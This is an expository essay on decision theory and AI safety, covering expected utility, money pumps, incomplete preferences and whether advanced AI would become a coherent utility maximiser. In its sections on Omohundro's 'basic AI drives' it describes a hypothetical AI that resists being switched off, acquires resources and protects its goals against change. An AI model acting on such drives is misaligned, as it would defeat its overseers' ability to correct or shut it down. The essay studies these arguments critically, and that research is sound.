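# Whether AI systems would have utility functions, and whether their goals would resemble human motivation

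## What it means to have a utility function, a goal or a motive

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that an observer can describe an agent's choices as maximising the expected value of those numbers. The modern idea comes from 1940s economics. In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, it became the basis for predicting that a sufficiently advanced AI would act as if it maximised one fixed utility function, however its makers built it. Critics doubt that any theorem supports this prediction, and they point out that people are intelligent without fitting the description. The disagreement is partly about how AI systems work and partly about vocabulary, because writers on both sides use "goal", "reward" and "utility" for things that can differ.

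### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences between pairs of options. An agent may prefer one option to the other or be indifferent between them. If its preferences put a finite set of options in a single order (ties allowed), numbers can represent that order, with higher numbers for better options. Any numbers in the right order will do. Because 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 1,000, the numbers don't yet measure how much better one option is than another.

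To get that information, decision theorists use lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which offer she takes. If she reaches that point at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale that runs from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok gets 0.75. This is also the expected utility of the lottery, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

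(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

So she will trade Bangkok for a lottery with a 4/5 chance of Cardiff, but not for one with a 7/10 chance. The numbers assigned to the end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and her choices stay the same, just as a day is equally warm in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The example assumed that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for this to hold. According to their theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In the debate about AI, "coherence" means satisfying all four conditions.

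Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu meets this requirement for those dishes, but it is less obvious that anyone must meet it for harder comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends largely on what "preference" means. If it means only what the agent would pick, they are complete because the agent has to pick something, but if it means a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no judgement about how the two compare.

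Transitivity requires that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, also likes tea at least as much as cocoa. Someone who instead prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea might pay for each swap and end up with the drink she started with and less money, which is the simplest case of a money pump.

Continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad option, some lottery between the good one and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Many people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny chance that a car kills them, even though they would say that no chance of death is worth taking for ten dollars.

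Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. If you prefer an apple to a pear, you should also prefer a raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of an apple to one with a one-in-ten chance of a pear, as long as both tickets have the same consolation prize. People regularly violate this seemingly innocuous requirement in experiments, and often see nothing wrong with their answers.

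The proof builds the utility function in the same way as the holiday example. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. By independence, every prize in a complicated lottery can be replaced by its matching best-or-worst lottery, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. The agent prefers whichever lottery offers the higher chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage proved a similar result in 1954 for agents who must rely on their own degrees of belief.

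### A function inside the system and a function that describes it

That theorem concerns a utility function that an observer derives from an agent's preferences. The agent could be a person, a firm or a program, and it need not contain such a function itself. Some machines do contain one. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagines a chess program whose utility function is the total number of games it wins in a given future. An engineer could find such a function in the code, read it and change it.

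In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Bales (2023) distinguishes two claims about advanced AI. The stronger is that the system will contain an explicit utility function and calculate with it, and the weaker is that it will merely act as if it did. He discusses the weaker claim because he thinks the difference doesn't matter for predicting behaviour.

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat that she thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is sound and 20 if it is not, and staying at home is worth 100. Going has an expected utility of 110, so she should go. A neighbour who has never heard of expected utility might sail off on a hunch, and the same numbers could describe that choice equally well. Thoma adds that people who are bad at estimating expected utilities may do better with rules of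 thumb, in which case the theory would be a good standard for judging decisions but a poor method for making them. Buchak, in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, notes that the theorem allows an observer to work out an agent's whole utility function from its choices between pairs of options, even if the agent does not know that function.

Philosophers disagree about whether the utility function derived from an agent's choices corresponds to anything real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient record of those choices. *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses an argument that a utility function that merely restates choices cannot explain what causes them and has only limited use in predicting new ones. The question matters in practice for AI because engineers can inspect and edit a component of a system, but they cannot change the system by editing a summary of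 its behaviour.

### Reward and goal

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores what the system does and adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This score, called the reward, is part of the training process, and a finished system can keep working without it. Unlike the reward, a goal is part of the system itself, and the evidence for it is what the system brings about when circumstances change.

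Suppose that trainers reward a delivery robot whenever it leaves a parcel at a green door, and that the green door is the northernmost door in every training building. A robot that heads for green doors will score well, but so will one that heads north, and so will one that aims at the reward signal and delivers parcels as a means to it. The trainers can't tell from the rewards which of these goals the robot has. They could distinguish the first two by testing it in a building with its green door on the south side, but they might find that no simple goal describes the robot well.

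In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, the easiest way to maximise it is to increase the number directly and stop playing chess. He compares the robot to laboratory rats that gave up food to press a lever wired to their pleasure centres. If the utility function is instead based on games won in the world, changing the register does not increase the robot's utility. The example assumes that a designer writes the utility function down. People who train a system choose only what to reward, and they have to find out afterwards what goals, if any, the training produced.

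Older writing often treated the reward used to train an AI system as the system's goal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of future AI, describes reinforcement learners as agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, and contrasts them with future systems whose utility functions would assign value to states of the world. This description of reinforcement learners is true by definition for the idealised agents in theoretical work, but for a trained system it is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

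### Four questions

To ask whether an AI "has a utility function" is therefore to ask several things at once. Four of them need separate answers.

1. Consistency: do the system's choices satisfy the four conditions, or come close?
2. Goal-directedness: does the system tend to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances?
3. Strength of motivation: how much effort, cost and risk will the system bear for a goal, and how far does that goal prevail over others?
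4. Human resemblance: are the system's goals, and its way of pursuing them, like those of people?

A system can be consistent without being directed at anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, mentions an agent that always takes whichever option is labelled "A". Its choices never conflict, but it has no recognisable aim in the world. An agent that only twitches on the ground is also consistent, since some utility function ranks exactly those twitches highest. AI Impacts also describes a company that pursues its goals inconsistently. It cycles through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. The company is still directed at goals, though it wastes a great deal of effort pursuing them.

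Strength of motivation also varies independently of coherence. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, returned the next day, and kept this up for a month. The bird was strongly motivated, but Omohundro uses it as an example of a flaw in a preference system. A perfectly coherent agent, on the other hand, can be idle. If no chess game takes less than a minute, a chess program with a utility of 1 for a won game and minus 2 for each minute of computing does best by never starting one.

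A utility function captures trade-offs, so if effort and risk count among the outcomes, it shows how much of them the agent will accept for a goal. But coherence doesn't require the agent to accept any minimum amount. The function also doesn't measure how strongly an agent feels about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank the three holidays identically and are both indifferent at the same 3/4 chance. The same utility function represents them both, even though the destinations might range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other.

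Omohundro finds it ironic that economists call their rational agent *Homo economicus*, since it describes people poorly, and he expected it to describe AI much better. A machine might still have humanlike goals. He allows for an altruistic AI that devotes its resources to world peace, which is a recognisably human aim, though few humans pursue it by turning every available resource into expected utility. A program that faithfully copied a person's mixed motives and changes of mind would resemble humans in both its goals and how it pursued them, and would probably fail the test of consistency.

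### Where the expectation of utility-maximising AI came from

Omohundro presented the argument in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco on the future of AI. He began with systems that can modify themselves. Everything such a system does uses space, time, matter and energy, and inconsistent preferences waste these resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will burn fuel driving in circles. A system that examined its own workings would have reason to remove such faults, so it would end up behaving as a rational economic agent, whether it started as a neural network or a theorem-prover.

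In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro also argued that the system would write out its utility function explicitly, because its future versions could serve its present goals only if those goals were clear. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not support this claim, which rests on a separate argument about what self-modifying systems would find useful.

The conclusion mattered because it seemed to imply that an AI with almost any goal would develop the same "drives". *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) derives four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the better-known statement of the case, defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's usual example is again the chess robot. It would resist being switched off because it could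 then play no more chess, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the whole case to that inference. More resources would let it play more chess, and with a long enough horizon, Omohundro told the Summit, "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". The robot would also protect its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, it resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

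If this is right, a harmless-sounding goal gives little protection, and people cannot count on correcting a powerful system after switching it on. The forecast also requires almost no information about how the system works, which is much of its appeal and a good reason to examine its premises. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes an early objection to the chess robot example. It points out that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to defend its power supply. This is correct for a program that searches over board positions, but the objection is much weaker against the kind of system Omohundro had in mind, whose options include actions in the wider world and whose predictions cover its own future.

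Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, developed the argument further. Bales, who credits both men, restates it as three claims. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four conditions will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales thinks the argument fails in this form, beginning with the first claim.

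## Whether inconsistent preferences can always be exploited

The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility relies on a claim about avoidable losses. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that chooses the dominated strategy gives something up for nothing, and if someone else gains what it loses, that person has exploited it. In these terms the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

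1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility, the agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how developers build AI systems and what trades those systems encounter. Premise 1 looks like a purely mathematical claim, and writers on AI safety have often attributed it to "coherence theorems". In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems they cite supports it.

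### Paying to go round in a circle

The best argument for premise 1 is the money pump against cyclic preferences. The drinker from the earlier example prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If she starts with cocoa, a vendor who knows her tastes can charge her a penny to swap it for coffee, a second penny to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. She then has cocoa again, and a hundred such rounds would cost her £3.

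The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* replies that someone who knows a vendor is trying to pump her can refuse to trade. Suppose the drinker knows that there will be three offers and that refusing any of them ends the trading. She can work backwards from the last offer. If she were holding tea by then, she would pay to swap it for cocoa. Giving up her coffee for tea would therefore leave her with cocoa, which she likes less than coffee. So she pays one penny for the coffee, which is worth it to her, and refuses the tea.

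Planning ahead doesn't protect her from every vendor, though. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs pumps that work on agents with foresight and cyclic preferences. For example, the vendor offers tea for a penny. If the drinker declines, he offers her free coffee, and if she declines that too, he lets her choose between free cocoa and free tea. She reasons backwards. At the last choice she would take the cocoa. She prefers coffee to cocoa, so she would accept the coffee when it was offered. She prefers tea to coffee, even at a penny, so she buys the tea, although she could have had it free by declining both offers and choosing it at the end.

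She could still avoid being exploited by deciding at the start to wait for the free tea and then taking it, even though by then she would rather have the cocoa. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to plans in this way. He denies that rationality requires such resolve, because he holds that rationality judges actions one at a time, and he also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. Philosophers debate this to learn what rationality requires, but a forecast about AI depends on whether a system would in fact keep to its plans, and a developer might well build one that did.

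### What the cited theorems establish

A money pump of this kind counts only against cyclic preferences. Premise 1 requires much more, because an agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation only if the agent satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). Thornley objects that some of the theorems don't concern dominated strategies, and that those that do either restrict only an agent's beliefs or assume part of what premise 1 is supposed to prove.

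The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies only that no utility function represents the preferences of an agent that violates one of its four conditions. It does not show that a vendor could exploit the agent or that the agent would suffer losses. Savage's theorem also does not show what happens to agents that violate its conditions.

Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. He has then spent £1.20 and will collect £1 whatever the weather. A bookmaker can do this to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and a related argument applies to people who revise their beliefs in the wrong way when they learn something new. But both arguments apply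 only to what an agent believes. A man whose beliefs about the weather follow all these rules might still have no settled preference between a picnic and a concert.

The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what premise 1 requires. For example, an agent might be deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. Carrying one scores 6 whether the day is wet or dry, while leaving it at home scores 0 if it is wet and 10 if it is dry. Each policy is then a point on a graph with one axis for each kind of weather. The agent can also randomise between policies. If no available policy dominates the one it has chosen, a straight line separates the available points from all the points that would be improvements. The slope of the line gives a probability of rain, and the chosen policy has the highest expected score at that probability, so undominated policies maximise expected utility.

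The theorem does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, because an agent can score every outcome with a single number only if its preferences are already complete and transitive. Without those scores, the policies can't be plotted as points on a graph, so there is no line from which to read a probability.

Thornley found the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which seems to be the origin of the claim. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from avoiding vulnerabilities instead of from assumed conditions. His derivation leaves out completeness and continuity, and it treats the absence of cycles as if it were enough to put all options in a single order.

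One critic of the objection replied that every theorem has assumptions and that no plain-English summary can list them all. He also offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent names a price for switching from any state of the world to any other, and no series of switches can return it to its starting state with a net loss of money. If it would pay to move from x to y, and pay again to move from y to z, then it would demand money to move from z back to x. The theorem shows that avoiding exploitation rules out cyclic preferences, but it assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch, and it does not establish a utility function. He and the objector eventually agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether leaving completeness unmentioned had been a serious mistake.

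### Preferential gaps

Completeness may seem to need no defence, since an agent has to pick something. If it sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, it is presumably indifferent between them.

A lack of preference, however, can be either indifference or a preferential gap, and slightly improving one option shows which it is. Suppose you don't care which of two pots you get, each holding ten dollars. If adding a dollar to the left-hand pot makes you want that one, you were indifferent. You may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better. Completeness rules out such gaps, so anyone who expects advanced AI to have complete preferences needs a reason to think its preferences will have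 no gaps.

### The two-step pump and the policy that defeats it

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a possible reason in 1997, and Gustafsson takes it up in his book. It is a money pump with three options: the egg with a dollar (A), the album (B), and the egg without the dollar (A-minus). The agent prefers A to A-minus because A includes the dollar, but it has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus.

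The agent starts with A, an egg and a dollar. It can swap A for B, and then B for A-minus, the egg alone. It has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it loses the dollar, even if it knew from the beginning what the offers would be.

At each stage, the drinker with cyclic preferences preferred the choice that led to her loss. This agent's preferences merely permit the losing trades, so it could have kept A, or stopped at B, without going against them. To avoid the loss, it needs only a rule for choosing among the options its preferences leave open. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A for B, the agent will refuse A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It therefore keeps the album, which is not worse than what it had at the start.

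Could the rule ever force the agent to act against its preferences? Thornley's proof that it could not makes three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will meet.
- The agent can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could cause trouble only if it excluded Y for being worse than X and the agent liked Z even less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that saw this coming would have taken X, so it could never have arrived at this choice. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences of choices.

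The assumptions about foresight do not weaken the argument much. An agent that doesn't know about a later offer may well end up worse off than it could have been, but so may a person with ordinary preferences who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win. We would blame her outcome on her lack of knowledge rather than on her preferences.

In the debate that followed, one defender of the coherence theorems tried to supply the missing step himself. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he argued, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent will not object. The rule is an answer to this, since an agent that follows it will object whenever the swap would leave it with less than it has already declined. The defender then asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not maximise expected utility and still avoids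 dominated strategies. A rock avoids them too, he pointed out, but only because it wants nothing. (Thornley's reply was that a rock makes a poor example of incomplete preferences, because one can describe it as indifferent between everything.)

Suppose an agent prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. It holds three apples and three bananas, and it accepts a swap for one apple and six bananas, which it can't rank against what it had. Someone then offers two apples and three bananas. The agent can't rank this basket against the one it now holds, so a careless agent might accept and finish with one apple fewer than it started with. An agent that follows the rule refuses, because the new basket is worse than the one it started with. The rule doesn't limit how clever the agent can be or how much fruit it can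 acquire.

Another participant objected that an agent with a single gap is almost a utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent may have any number of gaps, and one with many might behave quite differently. He also conceded that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could might well end up with something close to a utility maximiser. He was arguing against the idea that the threat of money pumps would turn an agent with incomplete preferences into a utility maximiser.

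The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Gustafsson's money pumps depend on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available. If that is right, options the agent has given up should not affect its choice, so the rule is irrational. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* disputes this principle. Even if the principle is a good standard of rationality, it is an odd assumption in a forecast about AI, because programming an AI to record past offers is fairly easy.

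Bales wants to predict behaviour, so he treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and he reads Thornley as asking whether AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. For his own purpose, he suspects that the money pump against completeness succeeds, although he mentions this only in a note and does not argue for it at length. Defining preferences by choices would not remove the gaps, however. A machine might reliably choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, yet choose at random between the album and either of them. An observer could call the random choices indifference, which would rescue completeness but violate transitivity, because the machine would be indifferent between the album and each egg option while still preferring the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. No utility function fits this pattern, whether the random choices are described as indifference or as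 gaps in the machine's preferences.

### Whether an agent would complete its own preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences might do better by its own standards without those gaps, even if nobody can force it into a loss. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both sides of this question. His essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it is offered. If it has no preference between an anchovy pizza and a mushroom pizza, it keeps whichever one it has. It resembles a committee whose members each have their own utility function and a veto. Nobody can trade it into a loss, but it can miss out on gains. If it holds A and doesn't prefer B, it will refuse to swap A for B, even when accepting B would let it get an improved A.

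Four years later Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents* that such a committee would have reason to remove its own gaps. They imagine that the two of them, David and John, share a pizza and attach these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David share a pizza. Every so often someone offers to replace it with another, chosen at random, and they accept only if both like the new one better. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could therefore agree that John will give up his veto on the first move and David will give up his on the second. Their joint preferences would then be complete, ranking the pizzas from best to worst as sausage,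 pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The bargain could be bad for David if offers to trade anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than offers to trade mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide whether each man gives up his veto, and set the two probabilities so that the pair end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this raises the probability of pepperoni by ten percentage points, David and John each gain 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", though they present this as an intuitive sketch for others to make rigorous, and they acknowledge that it assumes the two men have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

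Thornley answered that the conclusion follows only for agents that use one particular decision rule, a shortsighted veto. The committee judges each offer as if no others would follow, yet it has enough foresight to sign a contract about future offers. If the agent had foresight throughout, it would see that accepting anchovy leads to pepperoni and could make both trades without a contract. An agent that was shortsighted throughout would never notice that it had missed the pepperoni, so it would feel no pressure to change.

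The argument could still work where someone with foresight, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Even then it needs a further assumption. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and that in half of all cases B leads on to an improved A, while in the other half A leads on to an improved B. The agent makes a mistake if it picks A in a case of the first type or B in a case of the second. If it picks A with probability *p*, its chance of a mistake is

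0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is, so the designer gains nothing by committing it to either option. If the split were 60 to 40, always picking B would cut the chance of a mistake to 0.4. Completing the agent's preferences helps only when some kinds of opportunity are more common than others, and it still leaves mistakes that foresight would prevent.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023), a formal answer to Wentworth and Lorell, defines two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. Opportunism is the stricter standard, and the two-step pump with the egg and the album threatens only opportunism.

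Petersen's decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan. Among the rest, it avoids those that were worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents following this rule are opportunistic, whether they know the outcomes of their choices or only have probabilities for them. The proof covers both agents that keep replanning and agents that reason backwards from the end. For replanners, it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Replanners with complete preferences face the same restriction, so it isn't specific to incomplete preferences. The proof doesn't require preferences to be transitive, only that they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

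He thinks Wentworth and Lorell were wrong to assume that an agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its default option only for something it strictly prefers. Wentworth replied, in the discussion of Petersen's proof, that an agent following the rule selects a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. The gaps in its preferences therefore seem to close after all, but all at once instead of gradually.

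Petersen's response relies on the difference between what an agent picks and what it would have been content to pick. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay. We could tell from other choices whether an agent is indifferent between two options or can't compare them. Suppose an agent is offered B and an improved A, and takes B. If it was indifferent between them, adding an improved B to the menu would make it choose the improved B every time. If it couldn't compare them, it might still choose the improved A.

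He also studied agents that discover options they had never thought of. Here the rule can sometimes compel an agent to choose one option over another that it has no preference about, because it must avoid ending up with something worse than it previously turned down. But there is a limit to this. If the agent's options fall into ten groups, and it can compare options within a group but never between groups, there will always be at least ten options among which its choice remains open. (This result leaves out chance events.)

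The exchange left some questions open. Wentworth was interested in designs that use gaps to make an AI accept being switched off, and he wanted to know whether the gaps would remain visible in such a system's behavior. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under his rule together with the other requirements of Thornley's design. Still, his proof is strong evidence against the narrower claim in premise 1, because it describes a class of agents that have no utility function yet avoid every dominated strategy they could have foreseen.

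### Transitivity, independence and continuity

*Money-Pump Arguments* offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence that Gustafsson considers compelling, and a weaker argument for continuity. But Gustafsson notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the money pump for completeness fails, the other arguments lose their support for that assumption.

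Whether intransitive preferences can be exploited can depend on whether the agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap between them, meaning that she prefers neither and a small bonus doesn't change that. Suppose a drinker prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but is indifferent between tea and cocoa. If a penny is added to the cocoa, she prefers it to tea, and presumably still prefers coffee to cocoa with a penny. Her preferences now form a cycle, and a vendor can charge her for trades around it. If she instead has a gap between tea and cocoa, the penny makes no difference and no cycle appears. The vendor might still hope that she will choose cocoa over tea, pay a penny to switch to coffee, and pay another to switch to tea. But if she foresees those trades, she will realise that choosing cocoa would leave her with tea and two pennies less, so she takes the tea at once, even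 though her preferences still violate transitivity.

Continuity is a weak point even if completeness is granted. Bales considers an agent that ranks three outcomes as good, middling and bad, and that will never give up the middling one for a gamble on the good one if there is any chance of the bad one. If the outcomes were a holiday, a week at home and death, the agent would stay at home rather than accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of dying on the trip.

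Suppose she already has a ticket for a holiday with a small risk of death, and someone offers to exchange it for a safe holiday that costs a penny more. She prefers the safe holiday, even with the extra penny, to staying at home, and she prefers staying at home to any trip with a risk of death. By transitivity, she prefers the safe holiday to the risky one, so she pays. She would pay the same penny whether the risk was one in ten or one in a trillion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. Many people would find her attitude excessive, but she hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss, because her penny removed a risk she cares about. This is the closest he finds in the literature to a money pump for continuity, so he concludes that premise 1 lacks support even if pumps for the other three conditions succeed.

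Bales sees no reason to assume that a sophisticated AI would also avoid quasi-exploitation. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It would then treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. It still wouldn't be easy to exploit. If a stranger promised the AI an infinite benefit in return for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether it could use the £100 better in pursuit of infinite benefits, which it probably could.

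One option is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This gives a tidy model of AI behaviour, as long as its users remember that nobody has shown the assumption to be true. Bales thinks this option is worth taking seriously. Another is to drop continuity and use a more permissive theory. The traveller, for instance, could rank her options first by the risk of death and then use the quality of the holiday to break ties. Mathematicians have developed such models, including some that also drop completeness. But they place so few restrictions on an agent that Bales worries they would tell us little about what an AI will do.

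## Whether development would push AI towards consistent preferences

A money pump harms only an agent that encounters one. Even if vendors could in principle exploit every violation of the four conditions, advanced AI would have consistent preferences only if something in its development produced them. Premise 2, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies, is therefore a forecast about what developers, markets and AI systems will do.

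### The pressures towards consistency

Bales bases the case for premise 2 on "optimisation power", the work and resources that go into making a system capable. Much of it will come from developers, who want each new system to outperform the last. Selection will add to it, because companies keep and improve their best systems, abandon the rest, and attract money when their systems do well. AI will also help improve AI, for instance by generating training data or discovering better training algorithms. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should gradually remove exploitable preferences, even if the developers don't know what a money pump is.

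Omohundro expected the pressure towards consistency to come from within the AI system, which would remove its own circular preferences. As Bales summarises the argument, this should be easier for an AI than for a person because an AI consists of code, and the AI would have an incentive to do it to avoid being exploited. Bales is unsure that advanced AI would modify itself in this way. A trained system has no list of preferences that it can edit. If it retrained itself instead, it would face the same problem as its developers, who cannot set its goals directly.

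### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Companies compete hard with each other, so we might expect their boards to have given up any costly way of making decisions. Yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can turn orderly individual preferences into a cycle. Suppose a board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, who rank three cities as sites for the company's headquarters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
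|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to put X above Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to put Y above Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to put Z above X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is transitive. An estate agent who proposed moves in the right order could collect a fee for each one and return the company to where it began.

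Bales suggests that boards keep majority voting because this kind of exploitation is rarely a problem in practice, or because voting has advantages that outweigh it. Democracies have a similar weakness, since successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. He admits these comparisons are only suggestive. Majority voting also shares power among people who would object to losing it, and a developer building a single AI system has no such reason to preserve cyclic preferences.

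Bales mainly argues by weighing the benefits of being immune to exploitation against the drawbacks. Immunity is worth only as much as the losses it prevents. To exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral, someone would have to know about those preferences, want to take advantage of them and have access to the mineral. Ordinary events could also lead the AI round the cycle without anyone planning it, but protecting against cycles that arise naturally requires only limited consistency. The case for complete consistency depends on there being adversaries who search for any weakness. He accepts that AI might be more exposed to them than people are, because an adversary could obtain its source code.

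But such an adversary would have other methods. Fraudsters take people's money by lying to them, investors profit from people who understand the market less well, and governments compel people by threatening force. These methods also work on people with consistent preferences, so an AI that satisfied all four conditions would still be vulnerable to them.

Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could use elsewhere. For example, improving the system's understanding of financial markets might protect it from larger losses than removing cycles would. Bales notes that this trade-off could disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything they wanted.

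Computation is another obstacle to perfect consistency. To maximise expected utility exactly, a system needs a probability and a utility for every state of the world it distinguishes, and thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. A system that only acts as if it had done the calculation has the same problem, because its choices must still match the answers. It could distinguish fewer states, but it would then miss details that might matter, or it could settle for an approximation. The amount of computation required is therefore a reason to doubt that a system would be perfectly consistent, but it could still come close.

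The last drawback Bales describes arises when one AI builds another. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can give its successor consistent preferences only by leaving out at least one of these. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will sometimes use resources to get A instead of C, which its maker considers worse. This assumes that the maker cares which outcome comes about, whoever brings it about. The example is also a problem for Omohundro, because an AI that rewrites its own preferences is in effect building its successor. But keeping the cycle may also leave the AI worse off by its own standards, so the example shows only that the AI could have an incentive either to change its preferences or to keep them.

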